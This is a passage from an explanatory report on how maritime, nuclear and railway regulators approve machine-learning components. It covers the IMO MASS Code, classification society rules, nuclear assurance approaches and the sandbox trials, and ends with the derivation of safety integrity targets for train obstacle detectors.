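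IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records a doubt about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates, and a request to settle this before adoption. The adopted text gives the task to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the government of the flag state. It does not explain how that government should get agreement from a coastal state when tests take place in its waters.

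### What chapters 9 and 10 demand of a learned component

The committee's report calls the Code as a whole goal-based, but when it describes the three parts separately, it calls the provisions of Parts I and II prescriptive and only those of Part III, which covers specific functions such as navigation, goal-based. Chapters 9 and 10, on system design and software, are in Part II and always apply, whereas an administration can agree to waive chapters of Part III. Although the report classes them as prescriptive, many provisions in chapters 9 and 10 are a sentence or two long and read like goals. Several headings in chapter 10, such as explainability, accountability and unintended bias, also appear in general lists of principles for trustworthy AI.

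**Testing and validation.** Systems should go through simulation, then component, integration and system tests, to show that they meet design specifications and operational requirements. Remote operators should take part in realistic scenarios before certification. Unlike the conventional steering program, the network cannot have a detailed specification to test against. The Code does not explain how far a test set can replace that specification.

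**Data quality.** Chapter 9 has one sentence on data management, which should ensure accuracy, integrity and quality. It does not distinguish the data a ship uses at sea from the data a developer used to train a network. Chapter 10 comes closer to covering training data when it calls for auditable "data sources" under the heading of transparency. An administration could use this to demand to know where the training images came from, who labelled them and which kinds of vessel they show, but it could also accept much less information.

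Ships must also keep at least 30 days of logged data, in enough detail to reconstruct their operations, including any automated decisions. A log that records only "no vessel detected" would not let investigators find out why the system reached that result. They would also need the inputs and the exact version of the model, as Boucault and colleagues argued for trains.

**Transparency and explainability** may be the hardest principle for a neural network to meet. Software should be "transparent and explainable" throughout its operational life and for all decision-making processes. Read strictly, this means somebody must be able to explain why the network labelled a particular patch of water as empty. The Alstom researchers' warning that common explanation methods can mislead applies here too.

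The next sentence of the Code supports a milder reading, in which the purpose is to give the relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation. A submitter could meet this with good documentation and training, even if nobody can explain each individual output. The milder reading seems more plausible, since the Code is meant to be technology-neutral and the strict reading would rule out most camera-based detection. But the text is ambiguous, and a cautious administration could insist on the strict reading.

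Accountability means that software should be auditable, and traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it. In the railway software standard EN 50716, traceability instead means linking each requirement to particular code and tests. Traceability to an organisation is much easier to achieve, because a developer can always name the company responsible for a neural network.

**Robustness.** Systems should work effectively in adverse conditions, and software should behave consistently in varied circumstances within its domain of use. The developer has to test this throughout the software's life. The Code does not specify which disturbances to test or how much performance may fall. For the container ship, the submitter and the administration would need to agree on ranges of fog, spray, glare and ship motion, and on an acceptable rate of missed vessels in each.

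A frozen model with controlled updates fits the Code's provisions on adaptability, testing and surveys better than a model that changes on every voyage. The adaptability principle says systems should be able to adapt to changing environments and tasks, which readers could mistake for permission to let a network keep learning at sea. But the Code also calls for continued testing, and for extra surveys after major modifications, including software updates that may affect a system's stability.

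**Controllability.** Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's information, verify its output at any time, and take over or override it. They can easily compare a box drawn around a detected boat with the camera picture. But a list of detections doesn't show the boats the network missed, so to check for those, an operator probably needs the raw camera view, the radar picture or some other source that does not depend on the network.

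The Code requires developers to prevent unintended bias but does not define it. On a ship, bias can concern types of vessel rather than personal characteristics. If most of the training images show large steel ships and European yachts, the network may be worse at detecting wooden fishing boats, and the people in those boats would carry most of the risk. The network's average score could still look excellent, because wooden boats make up a small part of the test set.

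Part III adds requirements for autonomous navigation, the function that the network supports. The system should continuously monitor the information needed for safe navigation, analyse the situation and predict how it will develop. It should avoid collisions in accordance with the international collision regulations (COLREG), and people should be able to override it immediately. These provisions also describe what the system must achieve, and do not distinguish between a learned detector and a hand-written one.

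The railway standard, EN 50716, marks machine learning as "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards, so a railway developer has to begin by justifying its use. The MASS Code is technology-neutral, so a maritime developer does not. But EN 50716 also lists combinations of techniques that an assessor must accept, and the MASS Code has no such list. The Code refers to existing standards for software quality and safety, but none of those it names is specifically about machine learning, so the administration has to decide which evidence is good enough.

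### How classification societies fill the gap

Classification societies have written more detailed documents, and three of them take different approaches. The American Bureau of Shipping's (ABS) *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) starts with the function, while Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) starts with the learned system. DNV, a society based in Norway, has a guideline for autonomous vessels, DNV-CG-0264, and a family of class notations called AROS, for autonomous and remotely operated ships. A notation is a label in a ship's class record that shows which extra rules the ship meets.

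| | ABS | DNV | Bureau Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Autonomous and remotely controlled functions | Autonomous and remotely operated ships | Machine learning systems |
| Status | Mandatory for permanently installed functions | Guideline used in agreement with flag states, plus class notations | Recommendations |
| Main way of sorting systems | Function and level of human supervision | Function, degree of autonomy and place of control | Learning approach, task and algorithm |

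ABS would describe the container ship with a notation such as AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2). This means the ship navigates autonomously while operators on board and ashore supervise it periodically. A comment in the ship's class record gives the severity of a failure of each function. ABS uses the level of supervision and the consequences of failure to assign a risk category. It considers fully autonomous, unmanned vessels case by case, because they raise further questions about maintenance, incidents and manning.

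ABS calls a function autonomous only if machines carry out all four steps of an operational decision: monitoring, analysis, decision and action. It would therefore apply the word only to the complete navigation function, not to a network that just reports boats to an officer. The MASS Code's definition is broader. It calls equipment autonomous if the equipment can determine a "control action" without human intervention under specified conditions, and it counts the acquisition or analysis of information as a control action. Read literally, this definition could include the network alone. A developer who advertises an "autonomous" system should therefore say which definition it meets.

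DNV's guideline is based on the same IMO circular on alternatives and equivalents, so a submitter can use the guideline to prepare much of what the flag administration needs. DNV acts as a third-party verifier for the administration and the submitter. The AROS notations cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. Each falls into one of four categories (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy), with control on board, off the ship or split between the two. DNV describes the approach, which combines broad risk assessment with functional requirements, as deliberately flexible.

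The Bureau Veritas note covers a model's whole life cycle, unlike the broader ABS and DNV frameworks. The developer documents where the system will operate, who is responsible for it, how the data was collected and prepared, how the model was designed and evaluated, and how people will monitor and maintain it. The note adds detail to some of the Code's shortest provisions. For example, the Code calls only for data quality, while Bureau Veritas lists accuracy, validity, uniqueness, consistency, completeness, currency, availability and relevance. Bureau Veritas also warns that more training data does not necessarily improve a model, and that irrelevant data can make it less accurate. The note calls for a bias assessment separate from the general risk assessment.

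For the container ship, a bias assessment might start by splitting the test results by type of vessel. Suppose the test set contains 950 steel ships and 50 wooden boats, and the network detects 945 of the steel ships and 30 of the wooden boats. It has detected 975 of 1,000 vessels, or 97.5 per cent, but has missed 40 per cent of the wooden boats, which a reader could not tell from the overall figure alone.

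However, the note excludes language models and refers readers to other rules for cybersecurity. It also excludes the integration of a machine learning system into a larger system, which is a serious limitation for the container ship. Whether the ship collides with a boat that the network misses depends on the radar, the steering program, the officer ashore and the time available to each. Someone could therefore follow the note carefully, document the network well and still know little about how safe the ship is.

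The ABS and DNV frameworks cover more of that wider system. ABS treats an autonomous function as a "system of systems" and requires risk assessment, integration tests and trials on board. A submitter could therefore combine a model-level assessment like the one from Bureau Veritas with a function-level or ship-level assessment. The two need to be connected, most obviously in the risk assessment, where the estimate of collision risk should use the network's measured error rates, including those for wooden boats. The MASS Code permits this but does not explicitly describe it.

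### What a trial shows and what a certificate covers

Several such systems have undergone trials on working ships. In Norway, DNV took part in SAFEMATE, a project that developed decision support to warn navigators about uncharted obstacles. According to DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety*, the partners tested it in bridge simulators and on the ferry Bastø VI, which crosses the Oslo fjord between Moss and Horten. The work contributed to the AROS notation and to DNV's methods for testing with simulators. The ferry trial is useful evidence that the equipment can run on a busy route, but navigators remained in charge, and a live test is not an approval to rely on the system. The MASS Code would not cover a passenger ferry in any case.

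Japan's MEGURI 2040 project is larger. According to the IMO report, the project's second stage involves trials with four ships and two remote operations centres, meant to lay the technical, regulatory and operational foundations for commercial use. South Korea told the same meeting about AI that supports maintenance decisions on board. This use is much easier to approve than collision avoidance because someone can usually check a suggested repair before acting on it.

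Unlike a successful trial, a certificate in the Code's standard form states that inspection and testing were satisfactory and that the autonomous or remote functions have been shown to be safe. An attached record lists the key systems, the modes of operation for each phase of the voyage, the limits, the fallback states, any permitted departures from other rules, and the approved control centres.

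The form has no field for machine learning. The container ship's record could describe its network as a "camera-based vessel detection system" without stating whether the detection rules were learned or written by hand. Readers can therefore infer little about the approval of learned components from news that a ship has been "certified as autonomous". To assess such a claim, they would need to know whether the certificate was provisional, which functions it covered and under what limits, and what evidence the administration had accepted for the model. A class notation such as AUTONOMOUS (NAV, OP2, RO2) has a similar limitation, because it identifies a function and how people supervise it but not how the software was developed.

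### Does required human oversight contradict autonomy?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the Code seems to contradict itself because it covers functions that work without human intervention yet requires human oversight and control. Friedman doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under such rules, and the minimum manning requirements add to that doubt. The analysis relied on an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public.

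The definitions in the adopted text partly resolve this objection, because they allow a person to be able to intervene. The text applies the word "autonomous" to processes and equipment that can, under specified conditions, determine control actions without human intervention. It defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". For example, a navigation system can choose and carry out a change of course by itself while an officer ashore watches and can stop it.

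The manning rules do not require people on board. A ship's manning document states whether crew or remote operators fill each role. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Only one master can be responsible for the ship at a time, whatever the mode of operation.

Friedman also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could run without human operators. The adopted text allows software, on board or ashore, to perform or supervise control actions. But it defines a remote operator as a qualified person and requires the ship always to have a human master with the means to intervene. So a centre could automate much of its work, but the Code does not provide for replacing the responsible people altogether.

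Others in the field see human supervision as normal. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (2023) argues that owners can be expected to keep ships under human supervision because ships are expensive. It adds that a voyage may last days or weeks and need relatively little attention for most of that time.

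That last point makes one provision of the Code hard to meet, and Friedman's objection still largely holds here. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task, and should have ample time and information to understand the situation first. An officer who has watched an uneventful screen for six hours may need several minutes to do so. If the network has missed a boat, the system may not signal that anyone needs to take over. The definitions of required oversight and autonomy are compatible, but an administration that applied this provision literally could approve autonomous navigation only where a takeover is always safe, which would allow little autonomy in narrow or crowded waters.

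### The road to a mandatory code

At its May session, the Maritime Safety Committee agreed to hold an "experience-building phase", in which governments and industry report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee ran out of time to discuss how to organise the phase. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), it meets from 14 to 18 December 2026 and intends to set up a working group to plan it.

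The group's draft tasks include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository, but they do not define the data fields. If the template recorded whether a function uses machine learning and what evidence the administration accepted for it, governments could compare their decisions and perhaps agree on common criteria.

IMO plans to develop the mandatory code from 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. In May, several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, though it may revisit that date.

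## Getting a learned function approved in a nuclear plant

The evidence a nuclear regulator expects for a learned component depends on how far the plant relies on it. For example, a neural network might use flows, pressures and temperatures to estimate the water level in a steam generator, the heat exchanger where heat from the reactor boils water to make steam for the turbine. If the level falls too low, the reactor loses its normal way of getting rid of heat. The plant could show the estimate to operators as a check on the ordinary gauges, use it to adjust the valve that lets water in, or use it to shut the reactor down automatically when the level is too low. These uses would need very different approvals, even if the network's weights were identical.

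### How plants sort their functions

Many countries use standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61226 puts each function that matters to safety into category A, B or C. Category A functions play the main part in preventing or limiting a serious accident, as a reactor trip does. Category B functions support them, and category C functions contribute indirectly. IEC 61513 then sets requirements for the systems that carry out these functions. It is the nuclear offshoot of the general standard IEC 61508. The category also decides which software standard applies. For the level network, the result would probably look like this:

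| Use of the estimate | Likely category | Software standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trip the reactor | A | IEC 60880 |
| Adjust the water valve | B, C or none, depending on the plant | IEC 62138, if the function has a category |
| Inform the operators | C or none | IEC 62138, if the function has a category |

The category depends mainly on the function's role in an accident, whereas a railway SIL depends on a target for how often the function may fail. The display in the last row would therefore move up a category if operators would depend on the estimate to manage an accident. Putting the network on a programmable chip doesn't avoid the rules, because IEC 62566 covers such chips.

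The United States divides equipment differently. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups: safety-related, important to safety, and nonsafety. Plants rely on safety-related equipment in an accident, for example to shut the reactor down and keep it cool. American regulations do not explicitly address AI, but Muhlheim and colleagues conclude that AI must meet the requirements for instrumentation and control because it needs a digital platform. The strictness of those requirements depends on the group, and plants can refine the grouping with risk estimates, such as how much a component's failure would add to the chance of damaging the reactor core.

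### Requirements that a network struggles to meet

Safety engineers want protection software to be deterministic, meaning it runs the same steps in the same order and finishes within a fixed time. A frozen network does this well, but its answer to an untested input is hard to predict. Suppose a conventional program trips the reactor when the level falls below 20 per cent. A tester who has seen it trip the reactor at 19.9 but not at 20.1 can be fairly sure what it does at 12 or 60. A learned model's output is often too irregular for testers to infer untested results this way, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the British regulator.

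Nuclear engineers also prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because they can then analyse most of the ways it might fail. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits in their plant and readily notice when one misbehaves. A low-level trip compares a measurement with a limit, so a network would add a lot of complexity for little benefit. Adelard notes that if engineers could state the right output for every possible input, they could probably build the function without AI. They can nearly do this for many protection functions, which may be one reason developers mostly propose AI for inspection, diagnosis and maintenance.

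It is also difficult to make redundant channels independent when they use learned functions. A protection system has several channels so that one broken sensor or computer can't prevent a trip. The American standard IEEE 603 is based on this principle of surviving any single failure. Copying the level network into four channels would protect the plant against broken hardware, but an unusual condition that caused an error in one copy would cause the same error in all four. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC raise a similar concern about AI systems that several reactors share. An operator could train four different networks, but conditions that are difficult for one may well be difficult for the others.

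The last difficulty is verifying the network against a specification. This is easier for the level network than for a network that looks for people on a railway track, because the water has a true level at every moment and engineers can measure the network's error. But the training data has to supply most of the specification, and plants record years of data from steady operation and very little from accidents, when the network's answer matters most. Engineers can simulate accidents to fill the gap, though the network will then learn any errors in the simulator.

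Faults are also harder to repair. A programmer can correct one faulty line of code, but retraining a network changes its behaviour for all inputs. Adelard considers retraining likely to introduce new errors, and concludes that removing every error from an AI component is effectively impossible.

### Relying on the rest of the system

In a 2024 joint paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also thought that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems.

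Sampling can show how often a frozen obstacle detector misses an obstacle, but the measured error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. A reactor protection function has to work in conditions so rare that nobody can collect a representative sample of them from real plants.

The regulators therefore suggest that the architecture around the AI may have to provide the necessary integrity. For example, a conventional program could limit how far and how fast the level network moves the water valve. The operator would then have to show that every permitted movement is safe, which is much easier than showing that the network always chooses the best one. The regulators expect AI to be very hard to justify where no conventional system could prevent the consequences of a failure. But they think some failures could be tolerable in a robot that works inside a glovebox, a sealed enclosure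 for handling radioactive material, because the robot spares workers a radiation dose.

People are a less dependable safeguard than a limiter. Operators trust their instruments because these are reliable and easy to check against one another. The regulators warn that with an AI system, operators might second-guess every output or get so used to correct outputs that they stop checking.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, brought together regulators, plant operators and technologists to examine AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that this group too stressed independent barriers, especially if a plant wanted to use AI to justify running closer to its operating limits. One option they discussed was checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. They concluded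 that explainability alone is not enough for uses with serious safety consequences. An operator who understands why the level network is wrong still needs another way to protect the reactor.

The joint paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and acceptance by one regulator does not bind the other two. The regulators did not expect consensus standards for nuclear AI in the near future. They advise applicants to start with the existing standards, identify the parts that don't fit, and find another way to control the remaining risk.

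International guidance is still general. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published a broad introduction to deploying AI in nuclear power, NR-T-1.26. In April 2026 it was still preparing a technical document on safety and security, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) chairs that work. ISO/IEC 5469, published in 2024, covers AI and functional safety across all industries.

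### The British approach: the operator makes the case

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the operator to decide how to meet them. As ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains, the operator's safety case must show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator would compare the level network's risks and benefits with those of conventional instruments over the plant's whole life. If it bought the network from a supplier, the operator would still be legally accountable for safety and would need staff who understand the product well enough to challenge the supplier.

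British practice divides the justification for a computer-based safety system into two "legs". The first, production excellence, is evidence that the developer worked to a high standard from specification to commissioning. The second consists of independent confidence-building measures, in which others thoroughly assess whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

Adelard expects both legs to apply to AI and finds problems with each. Production excellence normally means following accepted standards, but AI development is experimental and good practice soon goes out of date. Even following a good standard perfectly would give less assurance than it does for ordinary code, because the steps that find and remove faults in code don't work on trained weights. An independent team can still analyse the program that runs the network and prove, for example, that it will not crash. For the trained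 model itself, the team can often do little more than feed it inputs and check the outputs.

Two legs are useful because a weakness in one need not affect the other. A neural network weakens both, because neither the developer nor the independent team can interpret its weights.

### The American approach: the applicant meets the rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses more detailed regulations. It also publishes regulatory guides, which describe methods that its staff find acceptable. Applicants may propose a different method but must convince the staff that it satisfies the regulation.

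ONR argues that goal-setting regimes like Britain's can accommodate AI better than rules-based ones, whose standards and guidance take time to mature. ONR is judging its own system, and the American evidence gives its argument only limited support. A 2024 review for the NRC by the Southwest Research Institute covered the American regulations and more than 500 guides, and found potential gaps in 71 of the guides. The NRC's summary of the result is that the framework is "generally sufficient". Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who presented much of this work, was similarly positive in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

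According to Nuclear Engineering International, few regulations specify that a person must carry out an action or that a calculation must use a particular method. There are exceptions: the rules on modelling emergency core cooling and on fracture toughness call for physics-based models. The review sorted the gaps in the guides into eight categories, of which five bear on control software:

| Gap in the guides | What it could mean for the level network |
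|---|---|
| Software for safety-related uses | The guides apply, but may need additions for AI |
| Testing before operation | The operator may need extra tests, including tests of malfunctions and fail-safe behaviour |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | The guides assume that people do the checking |
| Implied manual actions | The guides assume that a person does a task the network would take over |
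| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators must keep practising the task, or need a switch to take it back |

The reviewers judged the guides on safety-related software adequate, despite the many problems Adelard found, because they were mainly asking whether the guides allow AI and can be used to evaluate it. A guide that calls for thorough verification can apply to a neural network without explaining how anyone could verify one. The institute itself wanted more guidance on whether training data is sufficient and representative. It also wanted fail-safe designs that detect inputs very different from the training data and stop anomalous outputs from spreading.

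An NRC working group then discussed nine options for filling the gaps (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). The group preferred new documents, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a universal guide on AI. It favoured less the options of revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards, writing new regulations or changing nothing. It recommended that each technical area choose the type of document that suits it, starting with the areas where AI will soon affect regulated work.

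Dennis also concedes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete. An American applicant, like one on a European railway, may therefore know which rules apply but not how much evidence will satisfy them. Dennis recommends that applicants meet with the NRC early and share drafts with it before applying.

Searches for newer NRC documents need to include "SI" as well as "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced the term "super intelligence", and the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with it in its communications, according to the agency's *Super Intelligence* page. The new term covers the same technologies, so an "SI-enabled" monitoring system may contain nothing more advanced than a small neural network.

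### The British sandbox trials

ONR and the Environment Agency have tested their approach in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal without making a formal decision. The pilot covered a robotic glovebox and the use of AI to support or challenge claims about structural integrity, according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023). A second project ran from September 2025 to March 2026. It used only frozen models, each doing a single task.

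In one proposal from the second project, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station suggested using machine learning to inspect X-ray-type images of welds. A first model looks for defects, and a second decides whether each defect needs action. A radiographer then reviews the images with actionable defects and only occasionally checks those the system has cleared. The target is to detect 90 per cent of actionable defects with 95 per cent confidence, which is the current industry standard.

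Suppose 20 of 1,000 films contain actionable defects and a system detects exactly 90 per cent of them. It sends 18 of the defective films to the radiographer and clears the other two. If the radiographer rechecks one in 20 of the cleared films at random, the chance of finding at least one of those two is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, or about 10 per cent. Over time, such occasional checks can reveal that the system is getting worse, but they will rarely catch a particular missed defect, so the safety case would have to rely on other layers of protection for that.

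The developers train and test the models on images of each type of defect, and neither set includes normal images. Such a test gives little evidence of how often the system would raise a false alarm over a sound weld, and every false alarm takes up the radiographer's time. Defects are also rare because manufacturers work to a high standard, so developers may need synthetic images or data from other applications.

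The other proposals came from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which manage old nuclear sites. In one, a network uses video of sludge dropping to measure how the drops deform and estimate how runny the sludge is. Qualified staff use the estimate to decide how full to load a storage skip. The provisional target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly.

In the second waste proposal, a network identifies certain items by sight to help separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste. The network currently detects about 80 per cent of these items, whereas the existing manual process has no recorded case of sending waste to the wrong place. A conventional gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items the network identifies. This should catch items identified by mistake, but it won't catch items the network missed if the detector checks nothing else.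 To match the manual process, the operator would also need to check the remaining waste.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with British regulation. This finding is weaker than an approval, because ONR had limited information and does not treat the report as a formal regulatory position. Whether the systems can meet the safety requirements depends on their detailed design. ONR suggests that an operator could start with strict controls, measure how often the AI is wrong in early use, and relax the controls that prove unnecessary.

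The interest comes partly from the potential savings. ONR cites estimated savings of about £20 million per new power station on weld inspection and more than £400 million on waste sorting. In March 2026 the British government also accepted a recommendation to set up a nuclear digital programme that would increase the use of technologies including AI.

### A mock application in the United States

The NRC took part in a comparable exercise with two national laboratories. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock safety application and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. The application was for a tool that diagnoses faults in the sodium purification system of an Argonne test facility. Some advanced reactors use liquid sodium as a coolant, and a component called a cold trap removes impurities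 from it.

The tool compares sensor readings with a physics model that engineers have calibrated on training data. When the two diverge, a reasoning program ranks the possible faults. It starts from a prior probability for each fault and multiplies this by how well the fault would explain the readings:

probability of a fault after the readings ∝ prior probability × probability of the readings given that fault.

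In an invented example, a blocked trap has a prior probability of 1 per cent and a faulty sensor 2 per cent. The readings have a probability of 0.9 given a blockage and 0.3 given a faulty sensor, so multiplying by the priors gives 0.009 and 0.006. Between these two faults, the blockage ranks first, with a probability of 60 per cent. If the engineers had set the prior for a faulty sensor at 4 per cent, its product would be 0.012 and the sensor would rank first, with 57 per cent, so a technician could be sent to a different component on the same readings.

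Sandia's reviewers asked how the developers had set these priors, how accuracy varied with each input, what happened when a sensor was removed, what threshold triggered a detection and how staff would know when to recalibrate the model. Many of the questions concerned deployment. Vilim and colleagues advise developers to think about deployment during research, and caution that the most accurate model might not make the safest system.

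The exercise is a limited precedent for two reasons. Much of the tool's behaviour comes from known physics, so it is easier to check than a deep neural network. The team also left for future work how to derive the required accuracy from the effect on plant safety, which an applicant would need to know before choosing a pass mark.

### Diagnostic tools in use

Plants have made most progress with tools that monitor equipment. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes models, from simple thresholds to machine learning, that detect abnormalities and diagnose their causes. Metroscope, a vendor at the meeting, said that more than 80 plants worldwide use its diagnostic technology and that it is 90 per cent reliable for steam cycles. In one of the company's examples, the software identified three turbine drain valves that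 had stayed open after start-up, and closing them recovered 6 megawatts of output. Metroscope's main diagnostic tool uses a physics model, while a separate part of the product uses machine learning to detect anomalies.

A wrong diagnosis of a drain valve mostly costs money, but the same kind of tool can also be used to monitor safety equipment. For the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined how condition monitoring, including monitoring that uses machine learning, could help plants meet testing requirements for safety-related components. The NRC is also studying monitoring as an alternative to quarterly testing of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. The tool would never operate the valve, but if the plant stopped the quarterly tests and the tool wrongly classified a stuck valve as healthy, the fault could stay hidden until an accident.

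The NRC is exploring a graded approach to such tools. Iyengar explains that scrutiny would depend on how much the monitored component matters to plant risk, whether the tool describes, diagnoses or predicts, what would happen if the tool failed, and how mature the technology is. A new learned model that replaced tests on an important valve would get close attention, while a proven one that tracked turbine efficiency would get much less.

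### Control and protection

Learned control of a reactor has had less regulatory attention. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page lists a 2021 talk on control algorithms for simulating boiling-water reactor cycles and a 2025 talk by Idaho National Laboratory on autonomous operation of advanced reactors. These talks show research interest, but not that a learned controller has run a real reactor or test loop. Neither the British sandboxes nor the American mock application involved a reactor controller.

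As of December 2026, no nuclear regulator appears to have accepted a learned component in a protection function. The evidence is indirect. Muhlheim and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI use at nuclear plants focused on nonsafety-related applications. In April 2026 ONR still knew of only limited examples of AI in operation, particularly in support of safety-related functions. ONR-commissioned research found no suitable way yet to assure AI where a failure would have significant consequences, but described many applications as feasible if conventional technology works alongside the AI. ONR now sees signs that a suitable architecture may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

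## Setting the safety target

Any learned component will sometimes be wrong, so before anyone tests it, the operator has to decide how often it may be wrong. The safety team starts with the number of accidents of a given kind that people will tolerate, then works backwards to the number that one function is allowed to cause.

### From tolerable accidents to a target for one function

Take an invented railway line with 20 driverless trains, each in service for 5,000 hours a year. Ten times a year, one of the trains comes upon a dangerous obstacle. The operator tolerates one missed obstacle in ten years, or 0.1 a year, so

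probability of failure on demand = 0.1 misses a year / 10 obstacles a year = 0.01.

The operator can also express the target as a hazard rate. The trains run a combined 100,000 hours a year, so 0.1 misses a year equals one dangerous failure per million train-hours.

IEC 61508 uses a hazard rate for functions needed more than once a year and a probability of failure on demand for the rest. Each train in the example meets an obstacle about once every two years, which is below that threshold, but the fleet meets ten a year, which is above it. Whoever sets a target therefore has to state whether it applies to one train or to the whole fleet.

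Engineers usually round such figures to powers of ten and assign them to safety integrity levels, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains for road vehicles. IEC 61508 uses these bands:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
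| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The example falls on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in both columns. The railway standard EN 50129 uses only the hourly rates.

Other safeguards can relax the target. If a separate system catches 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the function may fail 100 times as often for the same number of accidents. R2DATO's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from a European research project on automated trains, accounts for existing barriers such as train protection before it sets a SIL for the driving functions. It does not cover perception, which is handled in another part of the project. Train protection can stop a speeding train but does not detect a person on the track, so it allows much less relaxation of the target for an obstacle detector.

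The safety target depends as much on the number of obstacles, which can change, as on the number of tolerated misses. The *Safety Performance Report 2024* from the Irish railway regulator, CRR, counts a record 158 train collisions in 2024, 375 per cent more than in 2015, and gives collisions with obstacles on the line as the main reason for that year's increase. If obstacles on the example line increased by the same percentage, the trains would meet 47.5 a year and the tolerable probability of failure would drop from 0.01 to about 0.002, so an unchanged detector would no longer meet its target.

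The operator also needs a target for false alarms. Thomas and Conrad's safety goals for perception include avoiding unjustified emergency braking as well as detecting objects and people. Suppose each train runs 5,000 hours a year with a camera that takes ten images a second. The camera would take 180 million images a year, so a false alarm in one image per million would cause 180 emergency stops a year on each train. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more obstacles.

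### Why the railway figures diverge

Published targets for railway perception differ widely. Thomas and Conrad report that Braband and colleagues derived targets in 2023 for selected automated driving functions, ranging from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The German research project safe.trAIn extended that work and settled on a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) applies the SIL 3 hazard rate to a driverless freight train's detector wrongly reporting a clear track. It justifies this level on the grounds that freight train collisions endanger fewer people than passenger train collisions. It adds that another German project, ATO-RISK, also considered SIL 3 the strictest level needed and described conditions in which a weaker level might be enough.

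Some of the disagreement comes from the units. On the example line, where each train meets an obstacle every 10,000 hours, a 1 per cent miss rate gives one dangerous failure per million hours. If trains met an obstacle every 1,000 hours, the same detector would fail once in 100,000 hours, at the weak end of SIL 1. With an obstacle every 100,000 hours it would fail once in 10 million hours, on the border of SIL 3. Its hourly figure would have improved a hundredfold without any change to the network. (To earn a SIL, the detector would still need the techniques prescribed for that level.)

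The figures also describe different situations. A slow train hitting a branch and a fast one hitting a lorry need different targets, as do freight and passenger trains. Even for a single situation, analysts must estimate how often obstacles occur, how often a collision kills someone and how well other barriers work. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27, but a SIL band spans only a factor of ten. ATO-RISK used a partly qualitative method because Germany lacked the data for a reliable numerical one.

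Another figure comes from assuming that a human driver makes an error once in 1,000 hours. Thomas and Conrad call this simplistic and note that it would set a comparatively demanding target for a perception system. Such a rare error would seldom coincide with an obstacle, so the driver would appear to miss almost nothing. But the assumption ignores obstacles that even an attentive driver could not have seen in time.

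### How far ahead a driver can see

Because the calculated targets are so sensitive to their inputs, a comparison with real drivers looks attractive. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, collected measurements of how far away drivers detect objects on the track:

| Object and conditions | Distance at detection | Type of evidence |
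|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m (median) | German field experiments |
| Passenger car, by day | 300 m (median) | German field experiments |
| Person without a jacket, by day | 240 m (median) | German field experiments |
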